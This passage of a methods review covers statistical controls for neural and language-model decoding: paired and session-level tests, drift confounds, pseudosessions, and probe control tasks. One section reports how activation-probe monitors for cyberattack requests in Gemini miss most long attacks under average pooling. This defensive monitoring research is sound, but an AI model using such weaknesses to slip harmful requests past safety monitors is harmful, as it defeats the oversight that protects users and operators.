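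Both inputs are tested on the same trials, however, so the difference between two scores can be more certain than either score. Trials that both readouts get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference, so a paired test counts only the trials where one is right and the other is wrong. The forecaster's lead over single bins was about 72 trials. Suppose only the readout of the rates was right on 186 trials, and only the single-bin readout was right on 114. If the two were equally good, these 300 trials should split about evenly. The difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √300, or about 17 trials, so a difference of 72 is more than four standard errors.

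The number of such trials is not public, but two readouts with these accuracies could disagree in this way on at most 52% of trials. Even at that maximum, the lead would be about 2.2 standard errors. So if the trials are independent, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of trials.

The trials are probably not independent, because trials in the same session share the same neurons and the same fitted readout. Trials close together in time can also resemble one another. One solution is to resample whole sessions. The analyst draws 39 sessions at random from the 39, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the two inputs on all the trials in the drawn sessions. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms an interval. If the forecaster helped a lot in a few sessions and hardly at all in the others, this interval would be wider than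 one based on individual trials. Resampling the ten mice would be stricter, though ten is a small number for this method.

The same problem is much worse for bins. If the 458,295 IBL bins were independent, the standard error of the bin-level response score would be 0.07 points, and the summed counts' lead of 0.6 points (62.9% against 62.3%) would look decisive. If the bins within each trial were completely dependent, the effective sample would be the 7,651 trials and the standard error would be about 0.55 points, so the bin-level lead of 0.4 points on stimulus side could easily be noise. The Steinmetz results have bin-level bootstrap intervals, which will be too narrow if the resampling treated bins as independent.

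Language-model data has similar groups. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes on true and false answers to a set of questions, with about seven answers per question. They warn that some of their intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats those answers as independent. When they compared ways of combining token scores, they resampled whole questions and kept the comparison paired. They also corrected for making 18 comparisons, since some differences among that many will look significant by chance.

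### Pooling token scores in language models

A probe on a language model can score every token (a word or part of a word), but researchers usually want one score for the whole text. They have to pool the token scores, much as Minnick and colleagues pool bins into a vote. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) compares several pooling methods, including the average, the maximum, the last token alone and the highest average over any short run of tokens. In attention pooling, the probe also learns how much weight to give each token.

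The average can miss a short signal in a long text. If 100 tokens of an attack score +5 and 900,000 harmless tokens score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The maximum would catch the attack, but any harmless token could then cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

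Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on very long texts was expensive, so they trained most of the probes on short ones. The harmless long texts in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

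| Probe | Pooling at test time | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless texts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear | Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention | Maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Rolling attention | Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

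The probes in both attention rows were trained with the same weighted average and differ only in how they pool at test time. Switching to the maximum eliminated misses on long attacks but produced false alarms on 44% of long harmless texts. The activations were equally informative in both rows, so neither score alone measures what the model represents.

In the overall error, Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention-weighted average missed most of the long attacks, but this weighting makes it look far better than the maximum. The ten-token average did well on both kinds of error, because it is short enough to pick up a brief attack and long enough to smooth out a single stray token.

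They trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. To compare methods, they resampled the seeds and repeated the selection. The rolling probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples, but only tied with a probe designed by an automated search. Like the ±0.2 in the spike study, the resampling accounts for chance variation in training but not in the choice of test texts.

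The best pooling method depends on where the signal is. Sadeghi and Becker measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In detecting whether an answer was true, the last token did best, at 0.957 to 0.969 in three models, and averaging lowered this by 0.007 to 0.016. In detecting whether a review was positive, averaging did slightly better than the last token, perhaps because sentiment is spread through the whole review, but the difference was not significant after correction. Taking the maximum was worse in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. They fitted the probe only on last tokens, so a probe trained on every token might have done better with the maximum.

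*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also supports averaging. Its probes predict whether a model's answer is correct from how widely the model's attention heads spread their attention. Averaging this quantity over tokens was best or tied for best, and taking the maximum scored within about 0.02 AUROC of averaging.

Learned pooling is not always an improvement either. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling did worse than a linear probe on averaged activations, even after reducing the class imbalance. An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to classify them, and with few examples of the rarer class it has little to learn from. On a dozen other classification tasks, where the training and test texts came from the same distribution, Kramár and colleagues' attention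 probes did better than logistic regression, with a median AUROC of about 0.975 against 0.944. These probes also contained a small nonlinear network, so the pooling may account for only part of the difference.

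## How does neuroscience rule out chance decoding?

A decoder can score above 50% on held-out trials of a two-choice task even if the recorded neurons are unrelated to the choice. This can happen when the recording and the animal's behaviour both change slowly during a session. Researchers therefore need to know what score those slow changes would produce on their own.

### Why shuffled labels give the wrong chance level

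The simplest way to estimate chance performance is to reassign the choices to trials at random, refit the decoder, record the score and repeat this several hundred times. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the neurons seem to predict the choice. This assumes that the choices could have come in any order.

Choices often come in runs. Suppose a mouse turns left on 80% of the first 50 trials and right on 80% of the next 50. Around the switch, the electrode drifts and loses one neuron. The rule "left if the neuron is firing" is then correct on 80% of trials, although the neuron is unrelated to the choice. Shuffling spreads the left turns over the whole session, so the rule scores about 50% on shuffled labels, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The real score is six standard deviations higher and looks overwhelming, but the correct chance level is about 80%. Any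 new session with this design would give about that score, whichever side came first, because the decoder can learn the rule in either direction.

Scoring on randomly held-out trials doesn't solve the problem, because those trials come from both halves of the session and the rule works on them too. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted at random over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated variable that switched every 50 to 70 trials. With random test trials, the neurons appeared to improve the predictions in all 1,000 simulations. Testing on runs of consecutive trials reduced the false positives to 54%, and testing only on trials later than the training ones reduced them to 1%. But when the unrelated variable drifted continuously, as running speed might, testing only on later trials still gave false positives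 in 61% of simulations.

The name "nonsense correlation" comes from the statistician Udny Yule, who in 1926 described a correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

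Harris argues that the unit of evidence should be the whole session. Neural activity is unrelated to behaviour if its entire history is statistically independent of the behaviour's entire history across repeats of the experiment. Each history can drift by any amount and still be independent of the other.

### The dispute over action values

The best-known case concerns action values. An animal that repeatedly chooses between two actions may learn a value for each one, an estimate of the reward that action will bring. Several studies had reported that 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, encode such values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that all of this evidence had at least one of two confounds.

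Nobody can observe an action value, so researchers usually estimate it with a model called Q-learning. If the animal chooses action i on trial t and receives reward R(t), which is 1 or 0, then

Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + α(R(t) − Q_i(t))

and the value of the other action stays the same. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. The probability of choosing action 1 is

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

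where β sets how strongly the values guide the choice. With β = 2.5 and values of 0.9 and 0.5, the animal chooses the better action 73% of the time.

Researchers fit α and β to the animal's choices, compute both values for every trial, and regress each neuron's spike count on them:

s(t) = b₀ + b₁Q₁(t) + b₂Q₂(t) + error

A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one of b₁ and b₂ is significant. With a 5% threshold for each, a little under 10% of unrelated neurons should pass by chance.

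Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner in sessions of about 174 trials, divided into four blocks with different reward probabilities. They also simulated neurons unrelated to the task, whose firing rates followed a random walk with a typical step of 0.1 spikes per second per trial. They found that 42% of these neurons were classified as action-value neurons, the same proportion as among simulated neurons that did encode an action value.

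They then repeated the analysis with real recordings, again pairing each neuron with values from simulated sessions that it could not have encoded.

| Recording | Neurons that passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing another task | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats learning from rewards | 43% |

Both the values and the firing rates change slowly, so neighbouring trials are not independent and the usual significance threshold is too low. Lengthening sessions by doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the share of false positives, because adding trials also lowers the threshold.

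Their remedy was to compare each neuron with action values from other sessions. A neuron passes only if it correlates more strongly with the values from its own session than with nearly all the others. On simulated data, this test let through about 10% of the random-walk neurons, as expected by chance, and found 29% of the true action-value neurons. At a stricter threshold of 1%, the standard analysis had classified 32% of neurons in the rat basal ganglia recordings as encoding the values from their own sessions. The new test reduced this to 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

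The second confound would remain even if nothing drifted. An animal can learn which action to prefer without estimating what either is worth. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with a single number, W, that sets its policy, the probability P of choosing action 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

After each trial, W changes by α(2R − 1)(a − P), where a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner therefore becomes more likely to repeat a choice that was rewarded and less likely to repeat one that wasn't. The model never computes an action value, but 38% of simulated neurons that encoded its policy were classified as action-value neurons.

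This happened because policy correlates with both estimated values, in opposite directions, and spike counts are noisy. So often only one correlation reaches significance, and the standard analysis treats the other as absent. Including the animal's choice in the regression barely helped (36% still passed). A linear readout fitted to predict Q₁ would have the same problem, since it could score well on a population that encoded only the policy.

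One proposed experiment changes the pair of reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, with a cue identifying each pair, and tests whether each neuron's activity correlates with the sum and with the difference of the two probabilities. If the probabilities have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a policy neuron should correlate only with the difference, while an action-value neuron should correlate with both. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

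### How strong is the reply?

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own earlier recordings from 27 rats that chose between two arms of a maze. They first simulated neurons unrelated to action values and found that the standard regression flagged slightly more than 10% of them, although the chance level in their analysis was 5%. Four stricter tests each flagged about 5%.

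Three of the four tests detected action-value signals in seven of eight brain areas when applied to the real neurons. The fourth test, the comparison with other sessions, detected fewer such neurons, but still more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. In all eight areas, every test detected signals for the value of the option the rat had just chosen.

Shin and colleagues consider the comparison with other sessions too strict for their task. Every session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side always switched between blocks, so values from different sessions tended to rise and fall together. A neuron that encoded value would therefore also correlate with values from other sessions. Shin and colleagues prefer two tests based on phase randomisation, which splits a neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount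 and adds the waves back together.

That preference is hard to accept fully, because phase randomisation gave many false positives in Harris's simulations. The difference may come from how the two groups simulated drift. In Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons, a change in the underlying rate fades to about a tenth of its size after ten trials (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), whereas in Harris's it could last for the rest of the session. Shin and colleagues matched their simulation to the correlation between neighbouring trials in real neurons, but the drift that imitates learning lasts tens of trials.

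The best evidence is the signals that passed the comparison with other sessions, because the shared block structure made that test harder to pass. Drift probably accounts for some, but not all, of the signals counted earlier.

On the second confound, Shin and colleagues found that 26 to 63% of action-value neurons, depending on the area, also followed the sum of the two values, which a pure policy neuron should not do. But in five of the eight areas, neurons followed the sum or the difference more closely than the value of either action. The rats' brains seem to contain a mixture of value-related signals, so it remains doubtful whether "action value" is the best name for what these neurons encode.

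### Building a null distribution from whole sessions

The right remedy depends on who controlled the variable. If the experimenter generated it at random, as with the side of a stimulus, Harris recommends the pseudosession method:

1. Fit the decoder to the real neural activity and the real labels, and record its score.
2. Generate a new sequence of labels for the whole session, using the same random rule as the experiment, including its blocks.
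3. Refit the decoder to the same neural activity with the new labels, and record that score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times. The p-value is the share of generated sequences that score at least as well as the real one.

The neural activity keeps all its drift in every repeat, and the generated labels still come in runs, so a score that depends only on drift should be similar to the scores from the generated labels. The test is valid with any measure of performance, including one that is not cross-validated.

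In some tasks the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier, so an experimenter can't simply redraw them. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes an exact test for this case.

Nobody knows the rule a mouse follows when it makes its own choices. Session permutation doesn't require knowing that rule, because it pairs the neural activity from each session with the choices from another. The researcher adds up the decoder's scores over all sessions and compares the total for the true pairing with the totals for shuffled pairings. A useful test needs at least five sessions, since five allow 120 pairings. The neurons can differ between sessions because the researcher refits the decoder each time.

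*Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to mice that turned a wheel left or right for uncertain rewards. The better side switched after about 150 trials, and the mice tended to repeat their choices, so drift was a serious risk. While the mice held the wheel still before the signal to move, the researchers could decode the coming choice only from the front part of the secondary motor cortex. A test that assumed independent trials might have detected the choice in other areas too.

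Session permutation can also produce false positives. Harris warns that if recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from day to day, the true pairing can score higher than the permuted ones for that reason alone. Pooling animals with different habits and different numbers of recorded neurons can have the same effect.

With only one session, a researcher can use the linear shift method, which compares the middle part of the behaviour with the neural activity at the same time and at a range of earlier and later times. A real relationship should be strongest without a shift. The method requires one of the two series to be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over the session. In Harris's simulations, the cautious version of the test gave false positives about 3% of the time.

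### Null distributions in the brain-wide map

Meshulam and colleagues needed different null distributions for different variables in the IBL recordings.

| Variable | Where the null labels come from | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus side | New sequences from the task's own random rule | 200 |
| Choice and reward | A simulated mouse that responds to such sequences | 200 |
| Wheel speed and velocity | Real movements from other sessions | 100 |

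The simulated mouse keeps a running estimate, π, of how likely the next pattern is to appear on the right, based on its own past choices:

π(t+1) = (1 − α)π(t) + α · c(t)

Here c(t) is 1 after a right choice and 0 after a left one. The model combines this estimate with the contrast of the new pattern to choose. Meshulam and colleagues fit its parameters to the real mouse in each session, then run it on newly generated stimuli to produce false choices with realistic runs. The null distribution is accurate only if the model behaves like the real mouse. If the real mouse gradually loses motivation or develops a preference for one side and the simulated one doesn't, the false choices will be too hard to decode from drifting neurons, and the real score will look too good.

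For each brain region in each session, the researchers fit a logistic regression with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero. They decode the pattern's side from activity in the first 100 milliseconds after it appears, and the choice from activity in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moves. They average the balanced accuracy over ten random splits of the trials, then subtract the median score from the null distribution. If the decoder scores 62% on the real choices and typically 55% on the simulated ones, the effect is 7 points. They combine the p-values from all sessions that recorded a region and correct for testing 201 regions, so that about 1% of the reported discoveries should be false.

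Subtracting the pseudosession score can noticeably lower a decoding result. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), Findling, Hubert and colleagues used the same recordings to decode how strongly a mouse should expect the pattern on the right, given the earlier trials. In one session, decoding from 160 orbitofrontal cortex neurons gave an R² of 0.35, but pseudosessions typically gave 0.07, leaving 0.28. They found this expectation in 73 of 242 regions, before correcting for the number of regions tested.

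Meshulam and colleagues could decode both the stimulus and the choice from many regions, but the choice from more. Decoding does not separate stimulus from choice, so they also tested single neurons while holding the other variables constant. In that test, only 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the stimulus, and 4% to the coming choice. In a separate analysis that pooled neurons across sessions and also controlled for choice, 104 regions distinguished left from right stimuli. They could decode wheel speed from 163 of the 201 regions.

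### Is the decoder reading the movement?

A real correlation with choice can still come from movement. Meshulam and colleagues tracked movements of the nose, paws, pupils and tongue on video, and in most regions more than half of the neurons correlated with at least one of these movements. They tested the correlations with the linear shift method, so drift is unlikely to explain them.

A decoder trained to detect reward may mostly detect licking. Decoders could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials using activity from nearly every region of the mouse brain, often almost perfectly. But the mice licked up the water they received as a reward, and much of the brain showed a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second that closely followed the licking.

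To decode the choice, Meshulam and colleagues used only activity from before the first detectable wheel movement. This excludes activity caused by feeling the wheel turn, but not activity from preparing the turn or from earlier movements of other body parts. Lebedeva and colleagues could decode the choice from every area they tested when they used activity from the 200 milliseconds before movement, but from only one area when they used activity from before the signal to move.

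Researchers can check for this by measuring how much video alone predicts. Findling and colleagues predicted the mouse's expectation from its tracked movements, subtracted that prediction, and decoded the remainder from neural activity. Regions whose activity had predicted the expectation well also tended to predict the remainder well, so the tracked movements did not explain the result, though movements the cameras missed still could.

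### Could drift explain the forecaster's gain?

In the spike-forecasting study, Minnick and colleagues do not report a test with pseudosessions or session permutation, or a baseline decoder that uses only movement. They also chose held-out trials at random, and this form of cross-validation failed in all of Harris's simulations of unrelated data.

This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, especially on the IBL task. A decoder that learned only which side was currently favoured, using drift, could predict the choice on up to about 69% of trials in the biased blocks (0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.19). Real drift would rarely follow every switch, so it probably contributes less than this. On the Steinmetz task, a mouse that has had enough water may hold still more often late in the session, so drift could help identify the no-go trials. Voting would strengthen either effect, because it averages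 out the noise in single bins but not slow drift, which stays the same throughout a trial.

Drift affects the difference between two readouts' scores less than it affects either score alone. Both readouts use the same neurons, trials and labels, so both can benefit from the same drift. If drift adds ten points to each score, the forecaster's gain of about four points over the flattened counts does not change.

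The cancellation may be incomplete, though. A forecaster predicts better if it tracks slow changes in firing rates, so its output could show how far the session has progressed more clearly than noisy counts do. Some of the gain would then come from decoding this drift more accurately.

Session permutation could directly test whether drift explains the gain. Minnick and colleagues could fit both readouts to responses from other sessions, cut to the same length, and measure how much better the predicted rates do. A lead of four points would mean that it does, while a lead near zero would largely rule drift out.

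Movement is a more serious concern for the comparison because, as suggested earlier, the predicted rates may mainly help detect movement. Scoring both readouts only on time bins before the wheel first turns would remove the most obvious part of that advantage.

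## How do language-model studies separate the probe from the representation?

Pseudosessions and session permutation both test whether neural activity is related to a variable at all. A sentence largely determines the grammar of its words, so the relationship between a language model's representations and grammar is real. Language-model researchers have mostly worried instead that the probe may have learned to work out the grammar itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from it.

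### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. Their control task draws a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and gives the word that tag wherever it appears. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in every training and test sentence. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe can do well only by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the word's tag. They then compute

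selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that add context. The table gives results for the first contextual layer as percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
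| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probes were only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but more than 20 points better at memorising random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may come from the probe rather than from ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did little to improve selectivity here.

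On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A simpler probe was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Choosing a probe by selectivity alone could therefore miss structure that is encoded nonlinearly.

### Many recent controls are weaker

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety uses of interpretability, describes a control task simply as random labels assigned to inputs. Many recent studies do the same, giving each example its own random label. But if no example appears twice, memorising the training labels can't help on the test set, so even a probe with unlimited memory should score at chance.

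*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average of 33.2% for such a control across 13 models on a three-class task. The control is useful for checking that test labels haven't leaked into training, but it does not measure the probe's capacity.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar check. An attention probe predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with 87.98% accuracy, against 31.85% for a linear probe. The attention probe scored at chance when trained on random labels, which the paper takes as evidence that it reads out information rather than doing extra computation. The check can't show this, because a probe that did a lot of its own computation would also fail to predict random labels on new questions.

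The distribution of the random labels matters too. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, gave each of 191 questions a random letter from A to D, with equal probability. They report selectivity above 25 points for a probe that reads a vision-language model's answer from its last hidden state. But the correct answer was A for 71 questions, so always answering A would score 37%. In their weakest model the probe scored 48.7%, only about 12 points higher. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing control tags in the same proportions as real ones.

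Some designs preserve structure that a probe could exploit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, much like session permutation, so any pattern tied to position survives. On a task with nested brackets, control accuracy stayed at about 24%, the level expected from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) prevents memorisation in some of its tasks by keeping test-set word sequences out of the training set.

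*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its character-counting task doesn't need a control, because a probe given only a token's identity couldn't determine the answer. That holds only if the test words are absent from the probe's training data, since the letters in a word never change and the probe could otherwise memorize the answer for each word.

For the spike forecaster, the closest equivalent of a word is one of the 16 contrast combinations, which recur throughout a session. A control could assign each combination a random response and fit the readouts to those labels. If the predicted rates beat the raw counts by as much on this control as on the real responses, they probably make the stimulus, rather than the choice, easier to read. If each trial had its own random label instead, both readouts would perform at chance, and the control couldn't help explain the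 difference between them.

### Does control accuracy measure only the probe?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should prefer a less capable probe. If the aim is to estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a label Y, they argue, the most accurate probe is always best. A probe's expected penalty on new data is

average penalty = H(Y | R) + estimation error

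The error is never negative, so the probe with the lowest penalty comes closest to the true uncertainty. On this view, a probe learning the task is the same as a representation encoding it.

One method changes the representation instead of the labels. A "control function" replaces each word's contextual vector with a fixed vector for that word, and the drop in estimated information measures what context contributes. For grammatical relations, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than the fixed vectors in every language tested, but by at most 12%.

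Their argument is correct for mutual information, but the claim about the predicted rates is about what a *linear* readout can use, so the restriction to linear probes is part of the claim.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a more practical problem with control tasks. They ran a control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, then repeated it after resetting all the model's weights to random values.

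| Probe | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Two-layer network | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Learned prompt | 74.5% | 7.7% |

Resetting GPT-2 to random weights changed control accuracy, so control accuracy does not measure the probe alone. The learned prompt, a set of adjustable vectors placed before the text to make GPT-2 itself output the tag, was the least selective of the three methods on the trained model. But with random weights it scored 13.1% on real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, so by that test it learned the least on its own.

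Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task in ELMo's first contextual layer but about 65% in the second, where they think word identity is harder to read. A difference in selectivity between raw counts and predicted rates would therefore not by itself show which readout had memorised more.

### Untrained models

Another approach replaces the model's learned weights with random ones while keeping the architecture, labels and type of probe the same. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) does this with networks that add context to word vectors. According to Hewitt and Liang's summary, the untrained networks did almost as well as the trained ones at part-of-speech tagging, and the trained networks did clearly better only when the probe was trained on fewer labelled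 examples.

A probe's score on a randomised model depends on which weights the researchers randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the processing of context. A linear probe then scored 96.3%, against 96.6% for the trained second layer. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights, and the score of a logistic regression probe fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The models and datasets differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from whether the researchers kept the trained word vectors.

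Recent studies still find that probes on random networks can beat chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) decoded sentiment from a randomised BERT using 300 sentences from film reviews. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-imaging analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper recommends testing results against randomised networks, including partly randomised ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in three current models and in random versions of them. The random versions scored 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84. The paper attributes the random versions' scores to similarities between word vectors that survive random mixing.

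Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on a random network isolates the effect of training, but does not show that the trained model made anything easier to read than it was in the input. A random network can scramble its input, so outperforming a probe on that network is a weaker result than outperforming a probe on the raw data.

For the spike forecaster, partial randomisation could be more informative than resetting the whole network. One version would keep the trained input weights, which combine the neurons, and randomise the later layers. If most of the decoding gain remained, learned pooling across neurons would probably be enough to explain it. The test would need several random seeds, because a single random network might decode unusually well or badly.

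### How many bits do the labels cost?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final performance. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

In their online code, Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block, so the total is

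L = t₁ log₂ K − sum over later labels of log₂ p(correct label)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block.

Suppose Alice sends 160 mouse responses, each left, right or no turn. The probabilities below are invented, and the second column in each pair gives the number of bits needed to send the block.

| Trials | Correct-label probability, rates | Bits | Correct-label probability, counts | Bits |
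|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | no probe | 31.7 | no probe | 31.7 |
| 21–40 | 0.40 | 26.4 | 0.33 | 31.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.50 | 40.0 | 0.40 | 52.9 |
| 81–160 | 0.60 | 59.0 | 0.60 | 59.0 |
| Total | | 157 | | 175 |

The two probes end up equally good, but the one on the counts needs more labels to get there, so its code is 18 bits longer.

Online code length can distinguish real tags from random control tags even when accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, a large nonlinear probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and only 93.7% on the real ones, but the code was much longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. Accuracy on this layer was misleading in eight of ten probe settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. In the first contextual layer, accuracy on a larger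 tagging dataset was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the codes were 192 and 294 kilobits.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and got similar results. More recently, *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) used description length to study how language models encode gender.

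With this method, a researcher still has to choose what kind of probe to train, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the length of an online code depends on the learning algorithm. A short code also doesn't show that the model made the information easier to decode, unless the code for the raw input is longer.

Unlike V-information, description length would give the spike forecaster full credit for removing noise, because cleaner inputs let a readout learn from fewer trials. Minnick and colleagues' calibration experiment provides some of the data needed to compute it, but they would also need the readout's predicted probabilities and the same measurements for the raw counts. Each trial should contribute one label to the code, because all its bins share the same label.

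### Why using a linear probe is not enough

Many researchers use only linear probes because they worry that a probe might learn the task itself rather than read what a state encodes. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, for example, describe linear probes as simple enough to avoid this problem.

A linear probe can't compute whether two neurons agree, so if it succeeds at a task that requires this, that computation must have happened before the probe. But a linear probe can still memorise labels. One that predicts 45 tags from ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors has about 46,000 weights, which was enough to reach 71.2% accuracy on random tags.

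A linear probe can usually fit any labels when it has more features than training examples. Zhang, Fang and Liang had 2,048 features and about 153 training questions at a time, and the ratio of features to examples is even higher for the flattened spike counts. Testing on new trials stops memorised labels from counting as successes, but it doesn't prevent overfitting. A linear readout of the spike counts could therefore fail either because the choice isn't linear in them or because the probe had too few training trials. Restricting the probe to be linear doesn't distinguish these explanations.

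### Giving the probe both inputs

All of the comparisons in the spike-forecasting study fit one readout to the raw counts, fit another to the predicted rates, and subtract the scores. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing. For a representation R and baseline features B, it measures

Perf(R) − Perf(B)

where Perf is the probe's performance. Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the probe both sets of features:

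Perf(\[B; R\]) − Perf(\[B; 0\])

The brackets denote concatenated features, and 0 is a row of zeros that replaces the representation. R now needs to add only the information missing from B.

The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose that word identity determines the part of speech for 90 of every 100 words, and that the other 10 are equally likely to be nouns or verbs. A probe on word identity is right 95% of the time. Now take a representation that records the tag of the 10 ambiguous words and is blank for the rest. If nouns are the most common tag among the unambiguous words, at 40%, a probe on this representation predicts "noun" for every blank and is right 46% of the time. Baselined probing gives the representation −49 points, as if it were useless. Conditional probing gives it +5 points, because a probe on both word identity and the representation gets every word right.

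Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in ELMo. They used the fixed word vectors as the baseline and measured V-information about part of speech in bits.

| Method | First contextual layer | Second contextual layer |
|---|---|---|
| Baselined | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Conditional | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Conditional probing halves the gap between the layers. Much of what the second layer seemed to lose was information already available from the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a later language model, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the deeper layers, but conditional probing showed that the part that the word vectors don't provide persists.

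For the spike forecaster, the equivalent test would be to fit a readout to the flattened counts and predicted rates together, then subtract the score of a readout fit to the flattened counts alone. It would also be useful to compare the combined readout with one fit to the predicted rates alone. If the combined readout did better, the forecaster must have lost or obscured something useful in the counts.

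The test might matter most for the IBL response, where the predicted rates and the summed counts both scored about 85%. The two readouts may fail on different trials, so the equal scores do not show that the inputs are interchangeable. If a combined readout scored 88%, the predicted rates would be adding information, even though they had no advantage alone.

But with limited data, the extra features can lower a combined probe's score. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied a language model acting as a customer-service agent. They predicted whether the output of one software call, such as a customer lookup, supplied an input to a later call. They had 1,129 pairs of calls, each with 10,240 activation features.

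| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position of the two calls (5 features) | 0.792 |
| Position and trained activations | 0.869 |
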